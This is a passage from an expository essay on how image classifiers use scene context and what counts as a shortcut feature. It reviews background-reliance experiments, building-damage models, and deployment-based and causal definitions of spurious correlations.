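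When an image is very poor, an object's surroundings can be as informative as the object itself. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that people viewing low-resolution images could identify a completely hidden object from its surroundings about as accurately as people could from its appearance alone.

Context can also impair people's perception. When Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into scenes where they didn't belong, people were less accurate than when they saw the objects with no scene. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports that even a fitting scene can do harm. In two online experiments with 300 people, participants were worse at noticing changes to objects that fitted the scene and at telling such objects apart. One theory of the brain predicts this, since it implies that people process what they expect less thoroughly. A scene may therefore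 help people recognize what kind of thing an object is but make its details harder to see.

### People and networks without the scene

Networks also gain from fitting scenes, but they seem to depend on them more than people do when the object is in plain view. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people objects of 27 kinds for 32 milliseconds each, on plain white, in a scene where the object belonged or in one where it didn't. People did best on white, less well in the fitting scene and worst in the wrong one. Seven networks with between 6 and 152 layers, tested on the same three kinds of picture, did at least as well in a fitting scene as on white, and the shallowest did better in the fitting scene.

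Seijdel and colleagues then added noise to the object but not the scene. The networks' accuracy fell only modestly in scenes that suited the object but severely in scenes that didn't, so the networks must have been relying heavily on the scene. The background had less effect on deeper networks.

The comparison with people is imperfect because the networks were tested on larger objects in the centre of the picture, while people had to find smaller ones in any of nine places. Objects are easier to find on a white background, which may explain why people did best without a scene here but benefited from one in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where a box had already marked the object's location.

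Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*. They trained networks separately on objects and on backgrounds and compared them with people. The networks were far better than people at identifying the object from the background alone, but people were better when shown only the object.

People sometimes depend on context more than a model does. Zhang and colleagues also built a network to combine object and scene, and seeing the complete picture multiplied its accuracy on the smallest objects by 2.5, while people's accuracy rose by a factor of 4.7. Without the scene, people lose little accuracy when the object is clear and a great deal when it is tiny. An ideal recogniser would behave in much the same way, since it would use the scene mainly when the object alone was not enough to determine the label.

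### What backgrounds were worth in 2020

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested what classifiers get from the backgrounds of photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish. To make pictures without objects, they cut out the box around each object and filled the hole with repeated strips of the remaining picture. They avoided software that generates a plausible filling because it might learn to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

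They also cut the objects out along their outlines and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the object's own class or of a class picked at random. Both kinds of picture have cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background's class separately from the damage done by pasting. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly.

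| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Difference between the two pasted versions | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The two versions of the network are equally good on original pictures, but the one trained only on the nine classes depends on backgrounds more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training pictures explained much of this difference. Networks they trained only on backgrounds got between 40% and 50% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds hold a lot of information.

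The best-known result from this work is that, for 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that led the classifier to answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure and does not measure how often misleading backgrounds occur. Some backgrounds misled the classifier much more often than others. The worst insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

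On ordinary photographs, by contrast, few backgrounds misled the classifier, and it needed the background for about 35% of the pictures. It classified these correctly when shown the whole picture but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself probably caused some of these errors, since the table shows accuracy falling by 6 to 14 points even when the new background came from the right class. Still, backgrounds clearly helped more often than they hurt for pictures like those in the benchmark.

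Of the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, the most accurate classified more pictures correctly from the background alone than the least accurate did, and it lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. The least accurate got 15.7% of the pictures right from the background alone, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the background came from a random class instead of the right one. For the most accurate, the figures were 20.6% and 7.8 points. Someone who regards context as evidence would expect this of a network that had become better at weighing evidence.

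Xiao and colleagues made a network nearly insensitive to backgrounds by training it on images of objects placed on random backgrounds. On test images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network. It was less accurate on the original photographs because it ignored real information in their backgrounds.

### Thirty-five models and graded backgrounds

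Later models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them on a new benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, which grades how badly an object and a scene mismatch. The grading uses the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of numbers *u<sub>i</sub>* for each class *i*. Classes with lists that point in similar directions are ones that the classifier treats as alike, so the distance between two classes is

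$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\, \lVert u_j\rVert}$$

The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. A scene counts as close to an object by this measure if the scene's original object belonged to a similar class. For example, a hen is close to a scene from which another bird has been removed.

The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with image-repair software, and checked each result by eye. They then pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes into 260 of these scenes to produce almost 954,000 pictures.

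Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower when an object appeared on black, white or random noise instead of in its natural scene. When shown the scene alone, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the thousand classes. The 13.3% figure can't be compared with the background scores from 2020, when there were only nine classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object, roughly nine times as many as expected if scenes and objects were unrelated.

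In the pasted pictures, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between object and scene grew. All 35 models lost between 9 and 19 points from the closest scenes to the most distant.

Bersch and colleagues say that the repaired holes and cut edges in their pasted pictures may leave traces. They chose each object's position and size without regard to how well it fit the background, which should keep the pasting from getting worse as the mismatch grows. When they controlled for placement, size, and some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, the average fall shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. Controlling for visible seams in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures made almost no difference. They couldn't rule out that objects match the light or perspective of some scenes better than others, which would be hard to separate from whether the object belongs there.

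The loss of 12 to 16 points has a similar weakness, since a cut-out on plain black is itself an odd picture. But the pasted objects were large, generally about half as wide or as high as the scene, and the human experiments suggest that context matters least for large objects. These numbers may therefore understate how much context helps with small ones.

The steady fall in accuracy also depends on measuring distance by how classifiers separate classes. With distances from a hierarchy of word meanings instead, accuracy fell and then rose again. Contrary to the average trend, accuracy tended to rise in 76 of the 260 scenes as the pasted object became less related to what it replaced. These scenes were more often man-made settings than natural ones. Nobody has explained this yet, but one possibility is that a living room can plausibly contain more kinds of things than a coral reef can.

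Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one model that divides a picture into 196 patches before combining them into an answer. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the right object but the final answer was wrong. The right class was nearly always among the top five. A simple rule for choosing again between the top two corrected 4,277 of these errors and spoiled 456 correct answers. The researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures, so it may do worse on others. In most of the additional errors at greater distances, the patches did not point to the right object either. Still, some of the harm from backgrounds seems to occur because the model weighs evidence it already has badly, and this can be fixed without hiding the background.

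### Damaged streets and single damaged houses

After a disaster, relief agencies use satellite images to find damaged buildings. Damage comes in clusters, because neighbouring buildings have often been through the same shaking or wind and tend to be built in similar ways. The condition of a building's neighbours is therefore evidence about its own, and some models are designed to pass information between neighbouring buildings for this reason.

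In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined how nine such models perform when a building's neighbours are misleading. Their benchmark had images from before and after 19 disasters, with a test set of 53,850 buildings. They compared each building's damage with that of the others within about 30 metres. Most buildings matched their neighbours, and the models gave the exact damage level for 94% to 96% of these. Only 3.6% clearly differed from their surroundings. The models missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones, and wrongly labelled as damaged between 22% and 43% of the intact buildings that stood among damaged ones.

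Isolated damage might be harder to see, so the researchers moved buildings to other places without changing their pixels. They left out floods, for a reason given below, and report results for seven of the models. When they moved a damaged building among intact ones, the models called it damaged in only 11% to 23% of cases. When they moved an intact building among heavily damaged ones, the models called it damaged in 73% to 87% of cases. Visible seams from the editing can't easily explain both results, because they would have to make damaged buildings look intact and intact ones look damaged. When the researchers removed the building and left the damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at 56% to 89% of the empty spots.

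Guo and colleagues measured what the surroundings contribute by comparing a simple classifier given the surroundings with one given only the building and a narrow rim. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives all four damage levels equal weight. For each level, it combines the share of buildings at that level that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that level that are correct. The score fell from 0.785 to 0.744 without the surroundings.

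Most of that benefit came from floods, where the score fell by 0.09, compared with only 0.01 in other disasters. The difference arises because the official damage scale defines flood damage partly by the surroundings. A building with water around it counts as having minor damage even if its walls look untouched. Detecting that water is therefore part of the intended task, so even someone who judges features by the intended task would have to count it as relevant. Outside floods, the surroundings added very little to the overall score, but they could reverse most decisions about buildings that differed from their neighbours.

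Hiding the surroundings solved only part of the problem. The restricted classifier correctly labelled 84% of the isolated intact buildings, compared with 75% for the classifier that used the surroundings. But it detected slightly fewer of the isolated damaged ones, 57% against 58%. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different from damage in a field of rubble. Some of the errors that look like over-reliance on neighbouring buildings must therefore have another cause. Combining the original models with two building-focused ones kept or improved the overall score while reducing errors on buildings that differed from their neighbours, so the two aims do not always conflict.

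### What the measurements can settle

These results show that a scene is more than noise around the object. They also make it hard to defend recognising objects without context as a general standard of good recognition. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw objects without context met that standard but could name only one in seven of the smallest objects.

But people who hold the object-only view can agree that scenes are informative. If they want a classifier to learn what a boat looks like, better prediction isn't their goal, so they can accept every number above and still object to the classifier using the water.

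Even for makers who mainly want accuracy, an average score can hide important failures. A model that labels each building the same as its neighbours will do well on most buildings and score well overall, but it is of little use to an agency looking for the one collapsed house in an intact street. Whether a gain on common cases is worth a loss on rare ones depends on how much harm each mistake does, which none of these experiments measured.

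Predictive value on a benchmark also cannot distinguish water from the photographer's tag, since both were good evidence within the PASCAL collection. To reject the tag and keep the water, someone who regards context as evidence has to ask how often each connection will fail where people use the classifier. That rate can vary a good deal from place to place. In the building-damage benchmark's disasters other than floods, 10% of the damaged buildings stood in mostly intact surroundings. In the Turkish town of İslahiye, after the earthquakes of February 2023, the share was 43%.

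## The view that the deployment distribution decides

A model that classifies buildings by their neighbours would probably make more mistakes in İslahiye than in most of the benchmark's disasters, even though it would apply the same rule to the same kind of picture. Many researchers judge context features by such differences, calling a feature a shortcut if its link to the label fails under the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and labels that a model encounters in actual use. This was the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious in Bell and Wang's survey.

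On this view, the photographer's tag is a shortcut because most horse pictures outside the benchmark don't have it. The water may be a shortcut for one user and good evidence for another, depending on the pictures each user classifies. Neither judgment requires knowing what the classifier's makers intended.

### Rules that agree on every test picture

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account and illustrates it with a toy problem. A small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow the same pattern. When the shapes appear elsewhere, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned to classify by location instead of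 shape.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

- all possible rules, including useless ones such as "answer star if there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too;
- rules that get the training pictures right, including some that fail on new pictures of the same kind (overfitting);
- rules that also get new pictures of the same kind right;
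- the intended rule, which continues to work when the pictures change.

A shortcut is in the third set but not the fourth. In the toy problem, the third set contains at least three rules, which classify by shape, by location, and by the number of white pixels. The pixel rule works because the moons are smaller than the stars.

A test on data like the training data can't tell these rules apart, however large it is. Two rules can only score differently on pictures to which they give different answers. If *A<sub>P</sub>*(*h*) is the accuracy of rule *h* on pictures from a distribution *P*, then

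$$\left|A_P(h_1) - A_P(h_2)\right| \ \le\ P\left(h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)\right)$$

Location and shape give the same answer for every picture that follows the training pattern, so the right-hand side is zero. Another million such pictures would leave the two scores equal. Separating the rules requires pictures that break the pattern. The location rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the counting rule fails when their size varies. Von Osten's ordinary demonstrations likewise could not show whether Hans was calculating or responding to his questioner's cues.

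In less artificial data, the rules usually disagree on some examples. The background rule for Waterbirds, for example, is right for 95% of the training pictures. On a test with the same mix, it would score only five points below a perfect rule, and somebody could easily mistake that gap for ordinary error.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the data also don't determine which one a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small detectors all over a picture. They add that more data rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts, since a larger dataset can have the same bias.

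Geirhos and colleagues' fourth set contains rules that use the intended features and also work on different data. They admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who thinks that only deployment matters would drop the requirement to use the intended features. If every star the network will ever process is at the top right or bottom left, location is as good a rule as shape.

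The two ideas also lead to different choices of test. Geirhos and colleagues say a good shifted test should have a clear intended solution and be hard for most current models. Difficult tests are useful for comparing models, but difficulty is a poor guide to what a particular user will encounter, since a classifier that fails on images of boats in the desert may never be given one in use.

### The same water in three places

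A small calculation shows how one boat classifier can be right to use water in one place and wrong in another. Suppose that boats and other things are equally common (even prior odds), and that what the picture shows of the object is independent of the water once the label is known. The odds of a boat are then a product of two likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{boat} \mid O, S)}{P(\text{other} \mid O, S)} = \frac{P(O \mid \text{boat})}{P(O \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(S \mid \text{boat})}{P(S \mid \text{other})}$$

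*O* is again the object and *S* the scene, treated here as either having water or not. A likelihood ratio is how many times more often something occurs with the label than without it. The first ratio, the object evidence, is above 1 if the object looks more like a boat than like other things. Odds of *r* correspond to a probability of *r*/(1 + *r*).

In training, water appears in 90% of boat images and 10% of other images. The likelihood ratio for a boat is therefore 9 when water is present and 1/9 when it is absent. Suppose the model has learned these numbers exactly and three customers then use it.

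| Place | Picture | Object evidence | Correct probability of a boat | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo library | Distant boat on water | 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Boatyard | Boat on a trailer, no water | 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Harbour camera | Water with no boat | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The photo library has the same statistics as the training data. The distant shape alone would give a 0.33 probability of a boat, and the water raises the odds from 1/2 to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. This estimate is correct, because 82% of such pictures in the library show boats. A model that ignored the water would usually miss these boats.

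In the boatyard, water is equally rare in pictures with and without boats, so its absence is not evidence for or against a boat. The model still multiplies the odds of a boat by 1/9 when water is absent. The object evidence must then multiply the odds by more than 9 before the model's probability of a boat passes one half.

The harbour camera always has water in view, so the water is no evidence of a boat there either, but now the model multiplies the object evidence by 9. It will report a boat whenever that evidence is above 1/9, which can easily happen with a buoy or a wave. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, accepts that using context isn't always harmful. It counts a context feature as harmful if the feature is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent, which fits this case.

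The model gives water the same weight in all three places, but that weight is correct only in the library. The model misses boats in the boatyard and raises false alarms in the harbour, so no single adjustment to the threshold for answering "boat" would help both.

The assumptions matter somewhat. Distant boats are mostly at sea, so in real pictures a small, blurred hull and water tend to appear together, and multiplying their ratios would count some of the evidence twice. Boats may also be more or less common than in training. If only one harbour frame in ten has a boat, the correct probability for the empty frame in the table is about 0.03, while the model still gives 0.69. But part of that error comes from the wrong starting odds and would remain even if the model had never used water.

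### When the tag disappears

Suppose that the photographer's tag appears on 20% of horse images and 0.1% of the others. By the same arithmetic, its likelihood ratio is 200, so the tag is far stronger evidence than the water. A missing tag is only weak evidence against a horse, with a ratio of 0.800/0.999, or about 0.80, because most horse images have no tag.

If the tags disappear in deployment, a well-calibrated model multiplies the odds by 0.80 when it should leave them unchanged. A horse with object evidence 4 then gets a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.80, a small loss compared with the fall from 0.80 to 0.31 in the boatyard. The size of the loss depends on how much the model infers from the feature's absence, and a feature that is usually absent in training supports little inference.

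So the missing tag can't explain all of the damage that people expect from a Clever Hans predictor. One danger is a tag on an image of something other than a horse. If a sports car has object evidence 1/20 for "horse", the correct probability is 0.05, but the tag raises the model's probability to 0.91. Something similar happened when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. How often this would happen in use depends on what else the photographer, or anyone with a similar tag, photographs.

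The other danger is that the model never learns enough about horses. If a model can recognise a fifth of its horses by the tag, learning what those horses look like helps it less. If a horse that should get object evidence of 4 gets only 1.5, its probability without a tag falls to 0.55, and nearly all of that loss comes from the weaker object evidence. Weak object evidence is a better explanation than the missing tag for why the Fisher vector classifier stopped recognising a horse after the researchers cut the tag out.

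*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separately measures how strongly a network encodes the spurious feature and how much it forgets of the features it ought to use. Early layers contributed mostly to the encoding and late layers mostly to the forgetting, and no single layer contained the shortcut.

Networks can neglect the object even when the object alone would be enough for a perfect score. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) discusses the hypothesis that models tend to rely on a simple feature that predicts less well rather than a complicated one that predicts perfectly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a theoretical study with experiments on small networks and image data, found that a shortcut was easier to learn when it agreed more closely with the true label.

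This counts against a view based only on deployment. During training, the model came to rely on the tag instead of learning to recognize horses, and the deployment pictures only reveal that gap. Removing the tags from those pictures would not teach it to do so.

### What reliance costs in use

In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) turn the deployment view into a formal definition. They study models that choose between optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function by trying out inputs. But the definition applies to any predictor *h* that estimates a target *y* from an input *z*.

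They split the input into a core part *z<sub>c</sub>* and a spurious part *z<sub>s</sub>*. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. In deployment it carries none:

$$z_s \not\perp y \mid z_c \ \ \text{(training)} \qquad\qquad z_s \perp y \mid z_c \ \ \text{(deployment)}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". By this definition, the water is spurious for the boat classifier in the boatyard and at the harbour, but not in the library.

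Now let *h̄*(*z<sub>c</sub>*) be the model's average output for a given core part, taken over the spurious parts that occur in deployment. The expected squared error in deployment then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h(z)-y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar h(z_c)-y)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(h(z)-\bar h(z_c))^2\right]$$

The cross term from squaring the sum is zero because, for a given core part, the output's variation with *z<sub>s</sub>* is unrelated to the target. The second term on the right is the variation in the output that the spurious part causes. This term is positive whenever the output varies with the spurious part, so such a model has a larger error than the same model with that variation averaged out.

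The condition requires that the spurious part carry no extra information at all in deployment. If the water still helps predict boats, the cross term can come back, and removing the variation may increase the error.

The formula also compares the model with its own average, which may be badly wrong. The harbour camera always shows water, so the output there never varies with the water and the second term is zero. By this measure the model doesn't rely on the water, yet it gives an empty frame a probability of 0.69. For the boatyard, suppose 5% of pictures have water, whether or not they have boats. Among pictures with object evidence 4, the model's mean squared error is 0.39, of which only 0.02 comes from the second term. A model that ignored water and always answered 0.80 would have an error of 0.16. The formula proves that varying with a useless feature adds error, but it can greatly understate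 the harm of having learned to use that feature.

Tanaka and colleagues' experiment shows why the strict condition matters. They picked two search programs that use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of the values unevenly doesn't affect the programs if the order stays the same. But the stretching changed 23 of the 59 features that their model used to predict which program would do better.

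On ordinary test problems, the model scored an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On stretched problems, which had the same correct answers, it scored 0.23. A model that used only the 36 stable features scored 0.45 on both. The comparison used 24 mathematical functions. When the researchers accounted for how the results might vary with a different choice of functions, they could no longer tell which model was better on stretched problems, although the first model's drop remained clear.

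Tanaka and colleagues warn that the unstable features mix information that fails with information that stays valid, and that the decomposition applies only to the part that fails. When they computed all the features from the ranks of the values, the model scored 0.66 on both kinds of problem. This was better than the model with only the stable features, so discarding the 23 unstable features had removed useful information. Adding stretched problems to the training data also raised the original model's score on new kinds of stretching from 0.24 to 0.58, but lowered its score on ordinary problems from 0.85 to 0.75.

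Water can also be partly valid evidence. In a hypothetical lakeside town where it appears in 75% of boat images and 25% of the others, its likelihood ratio is 3 when present and 1/3 when absent. The trained model multiplies the odds of a boat by 9 or 1/9 instead, so its odds are wrong by a factor of three. A model that ignores water is wrong by the same factor in the other direction. If the link between water and boats were slightly stronger, using water as learned would be the smaller error, and if it were slightly weaker, ignoring water would be. Simply deciding whether to call water a shortcut would hide the fact that the best policy is to give it less weight than the trained model does.

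### Which distribution?

This view requires someone to specify where people will use the model, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do. Researchers ask that a correlation hold "in general", in the real world or under natural shifts, but seldom say which pictures they mean. A correlation may pass if a natural shift means photographs from another city, but fail if it means photographs from another continent.

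Requiring a correlation to hold on every possible distribution doesn't help, because every correlation fails on some distribution and would therefore count as spurious. Bell and Wang argue this by analogy with Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, roughly that no search method beats the others on average over all possible problems.

Selecting examples can make both context features and the object's own features fail, even if every label is correct. Take any visible feature that some boats lack and some other things have. In a collection of only those boats and those other things, the feature is evidence against a boat. For water, the collection would contain boats on trailers and empty harbours. For the outline of a hull, it would contain boats under tarpaulins and playground frames in the shape of a boat. The demand that a feature work everywhere therefore can't be used to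 rule out context in particular.

Some language researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) reports that Gardner and colleagues (2021) call a single feature spuriously correlated unless it leaves all the labels equally likely. They conclude that all simple correlations between features and labels in language understanding are spurious. The word "excellent" predicts a favourable film review, but a "not" in front of it reverses the meaning, and negation may be more common in one collection of reviews than in another. This is a reasonable warning against trusting single words, but a definition that makes every simple correlation spurious can't distinguish the horse tag from other predictive features.

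The obvious remedy is to count only some distributions. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* restricts the definition to natural shifts, those found in passively collected data, and gives a green stop sign as an example of an unnatural one. This restriction probably excludes a collection of playground frames and tarpaulins, though photos from a boatyard in winter would be close to such a collection. The definition also doesn't specify how many boatyard photos a photo library's classifier has to handle.

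It seems better to specify where a classifier will be used than to ask whether a feature is a shortcut in general. "Water is a shortcut" then becomes "water is a shortcut for this classifier at this harbour", which somebody can check. Bell and Wang mention a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that would help with choosing the place, which is to have parties with different interests, including the intended users, define the tests. The drawback is that a developer can no longer certify a feature once and for all.

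This view has a considerable drawback when one model has many users. Suppose that 80% of the boat classifier's pictures come from the photo library, 10% from the boatyard and 10% from the harbour, with boats in half the pictures from each. The likelihood ratio of water is about 4.5 over the whole mix, which isn't correct for any individual customer. A model retrained on the mix would lower the score for the library's distant boat from 0.82 to 0.69 and still give the harbour's empty frame 0.53. Overall accuracy would mostly reflect performance on the library's pictures, because they make up most of the mix.

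### Models built before anyone knows their use

The problem is even harder when developers train a model that other people later adapt to their own tasks. Such a model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a user trains a small classifier on top of it. The developers often use unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, so there may be no classes yet for a feature to be linked to.

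Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined several of these models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. To see why a model treats two pictures as similar, they used an extension of LRP that assigns relevance to pairs of regions, one from each picture.

One test used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and their captions. The researchers combined X-rays from an old archive, which had no COVID-19 cases, with a newer collection from many sources, and trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation. Its accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every archive image correctly, but its accuracy on the newer collection was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative images there. The test set had only 25 such images, so the 40% figure is rough. The relevance analysis showed that PubMedCLIP treated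 COVID-19 images as similar because of written annotations on them.

The next test used three general models. CLIP learns by matching pictures from the internet with their texts. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture. The researchers trained classifiers on these representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and then 16 kinds of fish. They added the same logo to every truck picture. They kept only the fish pictures that included people, and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, alongside that of an ordinary network trained on labelled pictures.

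| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, people present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP judged two garbage trucks similar because of a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the trucks. In the fish pictures the researchers examined, all three unsupervised models responded to the people and hardly to the fish. The losses are moderate, and CLIP still did better than SimCLR and Barlow Twins on both altered sets. But the unsupervised models were on average less stable than the one trained with labels.

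Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these habits less to the data than to the training methods. A person in the middle of a photograph usually appears in both crops taken from it, so a model can match the crops by recognising the person. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. The developers rewarded the models for making these matches, and the features worked for that purpose.

Under the deployment view, the verdict on such a model depends on the task. Kauffmann and colleagues accept that features representing people may be useful for many later tasks. A representation that responds to anglers would suit someone looking for photographs with people in them, but not someone sorting fish. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on trucks with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the original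 pictures. Those parts would presumably still be useful for reading shop signs.

The same worry applies to later pretrained models for microscope slides of tissue, where staining and scanners leave a trace of the medical centre that prepared the slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that all of them strongly represented the centre. Errors in classifying cancer types came from confusion with other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

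These teams can test a model before knowing who will use it, because they have agreed in advance on a feature that no diagnosis should depend on. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a benchmark of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, which measures whether a slide's nearest neighbours in the representation share its biology or its centre. This measure seems to be related to performance in later use. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) finds no uniformly robust model, but the models in which biology dominated lost less accuracy to shortcuts in later tasks. Testing this way is sensible, though it relies partly on the view that the intended task decides.

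Pretraining isn't always harmful. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the features that defined the true label influenced a pretrained network more than one without pretraining.

### Fog and the hull

Even if we specified where a model will be used and tested it there, we could still be unsure what a failure means. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple program that finds defects in factory products by comparing each new photograph with photographs of good products. They replaced the method for shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths out fine noise. The program's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

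The relevance maps showed that the program had been relying partly on fine-grained noise in the background, so it is fair to blame the noise. But the noise had been helping until someone improved the software, so on the deployment view it became a shortcut only then.

Other failures involve no such feature. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, objects that a change in conditions makes almost any model worse, so worse performance doesn't show that the model learned the wrong features. A boat detector can get worse in this way too. Suppose that in clear weather a hull is visible in 95% of boat pictures and 1% of others, so that a missing hull has a likelihood ratio of about 1/20. In fog the hull is visible in only half of the boat pictures, and the correct ratio for a missing hull is about 1/2. A model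 trained in clear weather therefore gives the missing hull about ten times too much weight, which is close to its error in the boatyard, where it gave the missing water nine times too much.

Nobody would call the hull a shortcut, although the arithmetic is much the same. A defender of the deployment view can answer that a visible hull is still excellent evidence in fog, whereas water in the boatyard is no evidence at all. That difference is real, and it matches Tanaka and colleagues' requirement that a spurious feature carry no extra information in deployment. But water in the lakeside town still carries some information, so by that requirement it wouldn't be a shortcut there, even though the model gives it three times too much weight. The defender has to accept that or find another way to distinguish water from hulls.

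*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* treats fragility as a symptom of a shortcut, not its definition. It traces the fault to the origin of the correlation, which existed only because the training recordings covered too few ways of producing fake speech. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* requires both that the model fail when the data change and that the link not be causal. By either standard, deciding whether the horse tag is a shortcut requires knowing how the tag got into the pictures as well as whether it will be there in deployment.

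## The view that causal structure decides

People who judge context features by causal structure call a feature spurious if changing it would leave the true label unchanged, however well it predicts the label. By this test, a copyright notice is spurious for recognizing horses because removing it from a photo doesn't change what the animal is, and water is spurious for recognizing boats because moving a boat onto land doesn't make it something else.

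Statisticians use "spurious" in much the same way. Bell and Wang explain that, on a popular view, a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. A spurious correlation arises by chance or because a third factor causes both. Their example is the correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase affects both, and changing the tides would not change the brightness. But the correlation probably reflects a stable natural phenomenon, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. A correlation can therefore be reliable without being causal.

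### Arrows between things and pictures

Researchers draw causal structure as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the graph for the horse pictures, one arrow runs from the horse to the pixels that show it, and another runs from the tag to the pixels in the corner. Many of the horse pictures came from one horse-themed collection that put its tag on them, so arrows also run from the collection to both the horse and the tag. The horse and the tag occur together because of this shared source, and no arrow connects them directly.

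In the graph for boats, by contrast, being a boat affects how an object looks and also where it is, because people keep boats on water. If the same object had been a car, its owner would probably have left it on a road. The arrow runs only from the kind of object to the scene, since draining a harbour would not turn the boats into something else. Photographers strengthen the link through selection by taking more pictures of boats afloat than of boats in sheds.

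*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) sorts shortcuts in text by the process that produces them. The label may generate the feature, a hidden cause may produce both, or the choice of examples may link the two. The water fits the first description fairly well, and the tag fits the second. But the test of changing the feature can't distinguish these cases, because it only shows whether the feature causes the label.

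### The same boat in another scene

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the test into a requirement for models. *Z* is something that should not influence the prediction, and *X*(*z*) is the input we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

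If *Z* is the scene, a boat classifier must give the same output for a boat at sea as it would have given for that boat on a trailer.

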